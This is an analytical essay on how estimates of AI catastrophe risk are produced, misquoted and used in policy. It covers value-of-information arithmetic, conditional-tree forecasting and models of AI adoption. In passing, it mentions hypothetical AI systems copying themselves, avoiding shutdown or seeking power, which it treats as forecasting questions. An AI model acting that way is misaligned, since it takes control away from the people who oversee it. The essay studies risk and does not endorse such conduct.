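In his earlier paper on when to stop using AI, Jones tries annual risks of 1 and 2 percent. He is open about having made up both figures, and says the range of uncertainty surely includes them. Invented figures can show that the advice changes with the risk, but they can't show which advice to follow, and Jones doesn't use them for that.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tabulates launch dates for a wide range of starting risks and rates of safety progress, including some he calls "perhaps unrealistically extreme". In a note to the online version, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. A grid is the most open of these methods because readers can look up the launch date for the assumptions closest to their own.

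Counting the cells in a grid of results can mislead because the count depends on which settings the author chose to print. In Bostrom's basic timing model, launching immediately is optimal in 13 of the 25 combinations listed earlier. Without the columns for starting risks of 1 and 5 percent, the count falls to 5 out of 15. Phrases such as "for many parameter settings", which Bostrom uses in his abstract, therefore partly reflect the author's choice of settings. The grid also doesn't weight its cells by probability, so it can't show which results are likely.

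*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) examines whether the world would gain from pausing science for a year, given that new technology might cause extinction. It uses forecasts from two groups, superforecasters and domain experts. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 once the dangerous period begins, and the experts' imply 1 in 4,375, about 150 times as high. For each forecast, the paper calculates how valuable the long-run future would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile. The answer is roughly 100 to 500 years of the present population's wellbeing under the experts' forecast, and 19,000 to 90,000 years under the superforecasters'.

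Someone who values the future at 1,000 such years should favour the pause if they trust the experts and oppose it if they trust the superforecasters. The choice of forecaster does not change the decision at 50 years or at 100,000. These conditional answers are more useful to a minister than a single one, but the minister needs a view on how much distant generations are worth.

### Figures taken from other people

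Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to assess the evidence on each danger in detail, so they rely mainly on published estimates "pending further investigation". For AI they use Toby Ord's 10 percent, and say their own view of the existential risk is close to his. Citing Ord tells readers where the number came from and lets them check his reasoning, but it adds no evidence to what Ord had. They also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would make their figure for the coming decade too high.

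Quoted figures can go out of date. Joe Carlsmith first published a 5 percent estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070, then raised it to more than 10 percent, the figure Shulman and Thornley cite. The gap between his estimate and those of the superforecasters who reviewed his argument is more than twice as large with the later figure.

Gan took the 75 percent risk of a full-speed takeoff from the AI Futures Project, which also proposed the kind of cap that Gan analyses. Gan's calculations at lower risks only partly make up for this reliance on one source, because Gan lowered the cap along with the risk.

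A risk figure produced by a model can look like a finding even when it depends on assumed inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, puts the probability of a global catastrophe at 80 percent if developers race through an 18-month takeoff and 87 percent if the takeoff lasts 36 months. The best-timed pause lowers these figures to 29 and 49 percent. The model's targets for how dangerous development is at a given moment are inputs that stay fixed throughout. If those inputs are right, the results are a fair way to compare a pause with a race, but a campaigner who announced that researchers had found an 80 percent risk would be presenting an assumption as a finding.

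### The AI Impacts survey in other people's hands

In the law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. They write that in a 2022 survey of AI researchers, over a third said AI could trigger a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They add that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent or higher.

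According to the footnotes, the first sentence comes from a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. For the 10 percent figure, the article also cites AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which had a different group of participants. The article therefore attributes one group's answers to another.

In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 10 percent on the question about losing control of AI but 5 percent on the broader one. The familiar claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of extinction is therefore supported only by the first question, and it leaves out disempowerment. A correct version of the claim isn't clearly less alarming. A ministry that can buy the illustrative programme in rounds would be justified in buying three at 5 percent and four at 10 percent, a difference of $3.4 trillion.

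The legal argument is hardly weakened, because Druzin and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, which requires only a serious possibility. They say that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is likely, and that there is no scientific consensus on the probability. They treat this lack of consensus as a reason to regulate now, while opponents of regulation cite it as a reason to wait, and the disagreement among experts can't settle which side is right.

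Critics of the survey have also made mistakes, such as complaining that only a handful of participants answered the questions on extinction. The organisers tested three wordings, and AI Impacts thinks the confusion arose because someone who glances at the results sees that only about a quarter of participants answered the version with a 100-year limit. In total, 2,637 participants, or 95 percent, answered one of the three versions. The organisers assigned the versions at random, so even the smaller group is a fair sample of the participants, and its size is not evidence of a lack of interest or a reason to dismiss the survey.

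According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 repeatedly said that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. They left out disempowerment, which the figure also covered, and presented the median answer of a widely divided group as a shared view. It is also easy to misquote a 5 percent median as "5 percent of researchers", which is a different claim. If 5 percent of researchers were certain of extinction and everyone else gave it no chance, the median would be zero.

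The headline of Scientific American's article, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", goes further than the article itself. The critics in the article argue only that the survey "may have been biased", as the subheading puts it, and none of them offers evidence that researchers' real estimates are lower. The text correctly reports that half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more.

A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London had about 4,250 respondents, 53 percent more than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which makes it attractive to anyone looking for a rival figure. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, objects in the AI Impacts FAQ that only 4 percent of the people invited took part, compared with 15 percent for hers. She adds that the UCL organisers apparently excluded about 20 percent of completed questionnaires and don't seem to have reported any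 check on how non-respondents differed. Grace is defending her own work, but the lower response rate is a real weakness. A larger sample reduces random error, which was already small with the 2,778 people in the AI Impacts survey, but it doesn't correct any bias caused by the 96 percent who didn't reply.

Anyone comparing the "3 percent" from the London survey with AI Impacts' 5 percent should first check that both are probabilities. A survey percentage may instead be the share of participants who name extinction as the most serious danger from AI. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could still name fraud or disinformation, because those harms are already happening. If every participant did this, the survey result would be 0 percent, even though each of them put the chance of extinction at 5 percent.

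### One in six

Politicians also quote these figures. In a lecture on 21 May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published online as *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh defined extinction as the complete loss of the species. He then said that Toby Ord had estimated the chance of "such a catastrophe" within the next hundred years at 1 in 6.

Ord's 1 in 6 is for existential catastrophe from all causes, which includes futures where people survive but civilization never recovers. Growiec and Prettner are among those who quote it as a forecast of extinction, and they also move the end of the period to 2100. Forecasts of extinction itself are much lower. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026 the average Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, including about 3 percentage points from AI. They caution that this may be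 too optimistic because forecasters lose no points for failing to predict extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1 percent. Quoted as a forecast of extinction, Ord's figure is therefore about three times the Metaculus average and 17 times the superforecasters' median.

Leigh does say later that a disaster that permanently prevents recovery could belong in the same category, which brings him closer to Ord's meaning. He also doesn't derive a budget from the number, so the slip does little harm to his argument. It would do more harm in a debate about AI alone, because Ord attributes only about 10 of the nearly 17 percentage points to AI. A speaker who cites 1 in 6 as the risk from AI inflates Ord's estimate of that risk by two thirds.

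Legislators can avoid such errors by giving no number. Druzin and colleagues quote an official analysis of California's AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The analysis describes the bill's aim as reducing catastrophic harms from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Because that wording includes no probability, readers can't use it to work out how much the bill was worth.

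### Misquotations that begin in the paper

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) reports Jones's conclusion as spending 1 to 8 percent of GDP a year, a range Jones doesn't give. About 65 percent of his simulations justified spending at least 1 percent, and the average across all of them was 8.1 percent. A third justified no spending, while his main example called for 15.8 percent. The post combines a threshold with an average, which makes the result look narrower and more certain than it is. Its dollar range of $290 billion to $1.5 trillion doesn't match its percentages either, because if $290 billion is 1 percent of GDP, then 8 percent is $2.3 trillion.

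Jones contributed to the confusion by writing in his conclusion that the inputs of his main example justify "more than 8 percent". That is true, since the example's result is 15.8 percent, but it sounds like the average from the simulations. Leigh's lecture likewise gives "above 8 per cent" as the result of Jones's baseline and refers to a "modest probability of catastrophe" without giving the number, so a listener can't tell that the average came from simulated risks of 0 to 2 percent.

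Bostrom told critics that his 97 percent cut-off doesn't mark an acceptable risk, but the table of these cut-offs in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is titled "Acceptable AI-risk if post-AGI life expectancy is 1,400 years". Opponents who quote him as calling a 97 percent risk acceptable are using his word but ignoring his explanation.

In one passage, Growiec and Prettner say the planner in their model would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.0028 percent, but the correct figure is 0.28 percent. Their table lists 0.0028 as a proportion, and their discussion uses 0.28 percent. Anyone who copies the first passage will understate the acceptable risk by a factor of 100, giving it as about 1 in 36,000 instead of 1 in 360.

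People on both sides have overstated what the same paper shows, including Growiec and Prettner, who wrote it. In the paper, they "refrain from any positive predictions" given the uncertainty about p(doom), meaning that they don't forecast the risk. But their summary on the online forum LessWrong, *the economics of p doom*, opens by stating that transformative AI "poses an imminent existential risk to humanity". Their model can't support that claim, because it takes the risk as an input.

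In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis takes Growiec and Prettner's paper as a reminder that some people who worry about AI are "serious pessimists" who want to end its development altogether. He labels this his own interpretation, and it has some basis. The paper concludes that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. But Pethokoukis treats a conclusion about how safe AI must be as a wish that nobody build it. The safety condition is the paper's main point, and its planner goes ahead below the 0.28 percent limit. Growiec and Prettner call for more alignment research so that somebody might one day meet that condition.

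### Checking a quoted figure

A reader who meets a risk figure in a speech or an article can put five questions to it:

1. What event did the original speaker mean, over what period, and on what condition?
2. Is the number a probability or a share of people, and if it summarises a group, is it the median or the mean?
3. Did somebody estimate it, or did a modeller assume it?
4. Do other figures quoted in support come from the same person or the same survey?
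5. Would the conclusion change with the next most credible estimate?

Growiec and Prettner state that industry leaders such as Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put p(doom) at about 10 to 25 percent, and they define p(doom) as usually meaning human extinction this century. But Amodei's range was for a civilization-scale catastrophe, which many people might survive. Growiec and Prettner's table has an entry for Musk but none for Altman. It takes its figures from a list kept by PauseAI, and lists of this kind don't always agree. Growiec and Prettner list Geoffrey Hinton at 50 percent, while *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which also draws on PauseAI, lists him at 10 to 20 percent.

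The statement does badly on the first question and not much better on the fourth. Its result on the fifth depends on the decision. If Amodei's catastrophe killed a quarter of humanity on average, his 10 percent would be equivalent, in expected deaths, to a 2.5 percent risk of extinction. The illustrative programme would still pass if most of the danger fell within its ten years, but it would fail if the risk were spread evenly over a century.

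## When a better estimate is worth paying for

A minister who doubts a quoted risk figure can commission more research before deciding. The most the ministry should pay for that research is the value of information, which is the expected net benefit of deciding after the research minus the expected net benefit of the best decision available today. This is called the value of perfect information if the research is certain to reveal the truth. If the researchers may be wrong, it is the value of imperfect information, which is never larger.

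Here the "true" risk of an AI catastrophe means the probability the ministry would settle on after seeing all the evidence that research could gather, since nobody can look up the actual probability.

### What the ministry would pay to know the risk

Suppose the ministry is 70 percent confident that the baseline risk is 0.1 percent over the illustrative programme's decade, and 30 percent confident that it is 5 percent. The programme costs $3.4 trillion and breaks even at 1 percent. Funding it loses $3.06 trillion if the risk is 0.1 percent and gains $13.6 trillion if the risk is 5 percent. If the ministry funds it today, the expected net benefit in trillions of dollars is

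**0.7 × (−3.06) + 0.3 × 13.6 = 1.94**

Funding the programme has an expected net benefit of $1.94 trillion and rejecting it yields zero, so the ministry should fund it. If the ministry could learn the true risk first, it would fund the programme only if the risk were 5 percent, for an expected net benefit of 0.3 × $13.6 trillion, or $4.08 trillion. Perfect information is therefore worth $4.08 trillion minus $1.94 trillion, or about $2.1 trillion. All of that value comes from not wasting $3.06 trillion in the 70 percent of cases where the risk is low.

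Suppose the ministry hires researchers who identify the right figure 80 percent of the time, whichever figure that is. They correctly report a high risk in 24 percent of cases (0.8 × 30) and wrongly report one in 14 percent (0.2 × 70). If they report a high risk, the chance that the risk really is 5 percent is therefore 24 ÷ (24 + 14), or 63 percent.

| Researchers' finding | How often | Chance that the risk is 5% | Average risk | Best decision | Expected net benefit |
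|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 38% | 63% | 3.2% | Fund | +$7.46 trillion |
| Low risk | 62% | 10% | 0.57% | Reject | 0 |

The expected net benefit with the research is 0.38 × $7.46 trillion, or $2.84 trillion, about $0.9 trillion more than from deciding now. With the research, the ministry on average saves $1.71 trillion by stopping the programme when the risk is low, but loses $0.82 trillion by stopping it in some cases where the risk is high.

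Less accurate research can be worth nothing. If the researchers were right only 65 percent of the time, a finding of low risk would still leave the average risk at 1.02 percent. The ministry would fund the programme whatever they found, so it should not pay for their work. Nobody can check whether people who estimate extinction risk are right 80 percent of the time or 60. This is a harder problem than the price of a study, which is rarely an obstacle because even a very expensive study costs almost nothing next to $0.9 trillion.

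### Answers that would not change the decision

If the 0.1 percent in the example were 1.5 percent instead, the average risk would be 2.55 percent, and funding the programme would have an expected net benefit of $5.3 trillion. A ministry that learned the true risk would fund the programme in both cases and get the same $5.3 trillion on average, so perfect information would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the only plausible figures were 0.1 and 0.38 percent, because the ministry would reject the programme either way.

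With the original figures of 0.1 and 5 percent, perfect information is worth the most when the ministry puts an 18 percent chance on the 5 percent figure. Funding and rejecting the programme are then equally good, and the information is worth $2.5 trillion. At a 90 percent chance, the information is worth only $0.3 trillion, because the ministry would seldom regret funding the programme.

A precise estimate is more useful for setting a budget than for accepting or rejecting a whole programme. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 5 or 50 percent. If the ministry must accept or reject the whole programme, learning which figure is right is worth nothing. But if it can buy the programme in rounds, as described earlier, it should buy three rounds at 5 percent, six at 50 percent and five if it doesn't know. Learning the true risk would keep it from buying two rounds too many in the first case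 or one too few in the second, for an average gain of $2.8 trillion.

### Questions that could change a long-run forecast

Researchers can't observe the probability of extinction by 2100, but they can look for earlier events that would change people's estimates of it. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such events. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events at successive dates that would greatly change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of those events, with the revised probability at the end of each branch.

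The team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions, selected some of them, and asked forecasters how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of extinction. The score for each question uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when a forecaster is sure of the outcome and highest at 50 percent. For a probability p,

**H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

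If the event has probability q, and the forecaster's estimate would become p₁ if it happened and p₀ if it did not, the question's value is

**H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)**

Dividing by H(p) gives the percentage of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. A score of 100 percent would mean the answer settled whether AI causes extinction. The table gives average scores from up to eight sceptical superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25 percent, and from concerned experts, who put it at 17 percent.

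| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers have to disable an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
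| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are feasible and will be fairly cheap to make | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Heavy AI investment, poor prospects for safety and little political attention to it by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI system passes tests of alignment by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Superforecasters also scored popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. The highest-scoring question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28 percent. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

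The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. Only four to six experts answered each question, and no two questions differed by a statistically significant amount. The 2030 question about people shut out of money and elections got its score of 25 percent from a single superforecaster, who gave the event only a 0.5 percent chance but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened.

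A high score also doesn't guarantee that the answer is worth money to a ministry. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two hypothetical examples of informative questions. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent would move to 3.37 percent if some event happened and to 0.41 percent if it didn't. A concerned forecaster who starts at 25 percent would move to 6.2 percent if a different event happened and to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Each event has a 20 percent chance, and the questions score about 9 and 5 percent by the formula above.

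Suppose all the risk falls in the programme's decade and the answer arrives before the ministry decides. The answer is worth 0.2 × $8.06 trillion, or $1.6 trillion, to a ministry that shares the sceptic's view, because it would fund the programme only if the event happened. It is worth nothing to a ministry that shares the concerned forecaster's view, which would fund the programme either way. The answer to the experts' favourite question, whether any capable system passes alignment tests by 2070, would also be worth nothing to a ministry that used their average estimate. That estimate would be about 25 percent if no system passed and about 10 percent if one did, both far above the break-even point.

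Conditional trees take a lot of work, and language models are not yet a good substitute for the interviews. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by having them propose informative questions about 293 events on a betting market, then measuring how far prices moved when the answers became known. The strongest models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

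### Tests, incidents and what has changed by 2026

Evaluations of AI systems are among the few sources of evidence that both sceptics and concerned experts say would affect their views. In the institute's eight-week discussion between the two groups, one of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would worry more if it did, and concerned experts would worry less if several more years passed without such a finding.

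Even so, participants' answers implied that this question would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The institute argues that if one question could be expected to settle most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

A test result also has to be interpreted, and a more accurate test would not settle the disagreement over what follows if AI systems can do AI research. Some people expect an economic transformation, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. Because of this disagreement, METR (2025) worked with the institute on a pilot survey in which eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how AI progress and society would change after several hypothetical test results.

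Evidence about capabilities is arriving quickly. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's LEAP panel predicted that by the end of the year the best AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. By 8 May, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. But participants in the eight-week discussion didn't regard progress in most capabilities as strong evidence about catastrophe, so more results like these may do little to bring their risk estimates closer together.

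Serious incidents might be more informative, but they may not happen soon. If AI causes an incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031. Combined with the experts' 62 percent chance of such an incident by 2050, this implies an overall chance of about 31 percent by 2035 and 16 percent by 2031. A ministry that waits for a disaster on this scale before funding a programme for 2027 to 2036 will probably still be waiting in 2035, when the programme should be nearly over.

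Most forecasts have changed only modestly so far. When LEAP members again rated AI's likely impact on a ten-point scale in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 74 percent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 percent raised their rating by more than a point, and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The scale measures how important AI will be, not how dangerous, so even a large rise would not necessarily imply a higher risk of catastrophe.

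Individual risk estimates can change much more. Seven of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study gave a new estimate of extinction risk in early 2024, several months after their first. Five had not changed their minds, but one had raised their estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another from 1 to 4.2 percent. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether events or working through the scenarios changed these two forecasters' minds.

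Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that three researchers associated with the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved them earlier again in 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence because its model and evidence have improved. Greater confidence alone would not change the ministry's decision on the illustrative programme, because that decision depends only on the average risk.

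### Late evidence and opposite reactions

The experts in the conditional trees study expected to learn much more from later events. Questions that resolve between 2040 and 2070 scored 5.9 percent on average, compared with 0.6 percent for questions that resolve by 2030. Someone who expects the danger to arrive within ten years would therefore get the most informative evidence too late to use it.

Even when the evidence arrives in time, waiting for it forgoes some of the programme's benefits. The ministry that is 70 percent confident in 0.1 percent and 30 percent confident in 5 percent would lose one year of its ten-year programme if it waited a year for the 80-percent-accurate research. If the programme's costs and benefits are spread evenly over the ten years, the expected net benefit of waiting is $2.55 trillion, still more than the $1.94 trillion from committing to all ten years now. If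 the research takes longer than about 3.2 years, waiting is worse than committing now.

The ministry does better still by funding the programme at once and cancelling it after a year if the researchers find a low risk. That yields $2.75 trillion, because the programme is worth running while the ministry waits for their findings. The comparison assumes that a cancelled programme costs nothing more, so the government's contracts should allow it to cancel at no further cost.

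New evidence can also push the two sides in opposite directions. If experts judged by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens were feasible, superforecasters would on average multiply their estimates of AI-caused extinction by 1.9, and the concerned experts would multiply theirs by 0.8. If no capable AI system passed alignment tests by 2070, the concerned experts would multiply their estimates by 1.5 and the superforecasters by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that superforecasters would take the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that nobody had built AGI. The samples are small, but a ministry should still ask forecasters in advance how they would react to each possible result, because otherwise it may pay for evidence that each side cites in support of its own view.

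### When delay teaches something

The decision to release AI widely differs from the decision to fund safety work because a government may be unable to undo it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals the harm, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one. If the initial probability that one is coming is μ₀, and a coming disaster arrives at a rate λ per year, the probability after t quiet years is

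**μ(t) = μ₀ × exp(−λt) ÷ (1 − μ₀ + μ₀ × exp(−λt))**

With an initial probability of 30 percent and an arrival rate of 10 percent a year, ten years without a catastrophe lower the probability to 13.6 percent. With an arrival rate of 1 percent a year, they lower it only to 27.9 percent, because at that rate a catastrophe would probably not have happened yet even if the danger were real.

A sector should switch when the yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected yearly loss, which is μ × λ × the chance of being stuck × the loss if stuck. Suppose switching gains $10 billion a year, being stuck would cost $1 trillion, the chance of being stuck is 50 percent and λ is 10 percent. The sector should then switch once μ falls below 20 percent, which takes about 5.4 quiet years if μ starts at 30 percent. If the sector could always switch back, it should switch immediately.

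In Acemoglu and Lensman's full model, the gains and losses both grow with the technology. They find that faster growth can justify slower adoption, because harm from a more capable technology is larger and a short delay forgoes little of a very large future benefit. The best adoption path starts with the least dangerous sectors and usually speeds up only when society is fairly sure no disaster is coming.

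This result depends on society learning equally fast however many sectors have switched. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that learning about harms by using AI generally favours faster adoption. A summary of his argument, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without real use. In that case, delaying adoption would postpone the benefits while society learned very little about the harms.

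An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. An AI service has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. It would bring society $10 billion a year for ten years if it is harmless and cost $30 billion a year if it is harmful. After one year it becomes clear whether the service is harmful, either regardless of use or only if somebody has used it. The government can launch it fully now, wait a year before deciding on a full launch, or try it for a year in a tenth of the market and expand it only if it proves harmless. The last three columns give the expected net benefit in billions of dollars.

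| What reveals the harm | Can the government withdraw the service? | Launch now | Wait a year | Trial first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | No | 20 | 72 | 66.8 |
| Time alone | Yes | 74 | 72 | 72.2 |
| Only use | No | 20 | 18 | 66.8 |
| Only use | Yes | 74 | 66 | 72.2 |

Waiting is best only in the top row, which combines the main assumptions of Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Gans's argument for speed is strongest in the bottom row. If people can learn only from use but can't withdraw the service, waiting is the worst choice, but a full launch is only slightly better. A small trial is worth more than three times as much as either.

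Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model, a regulator faces a company that may know more about the dangers but bears less of the harm or captures more of the gains. The regulator caps the technology's expansion at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows. The cap changes as evidence arrives, and the company may always go more slowly. A company that does so may have learned something worrying or expect to learn more soon, and society benefits from its caution.

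Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows or learns. The regulator doesn't need to know how the company forms its beliefs, but it needs its own estimate of the danger to set the limit. They also note that slowing down can allow time to make the technology safer, which is a separate benefit from learning how dangerous it is.

These models are a better guide to harms that people can survive than to extinction. A trial in a tenth of the market helps because it limits the damage to about a tenth. If one small deployment could kill everyone, starting small would not limit the damage, and a regulator could not learn from the disaster afterwards. The evidence would have to come from weaker systems, controlled tests or smaller accidents, and it would be useful only if it helped predict what a stronger system would do.
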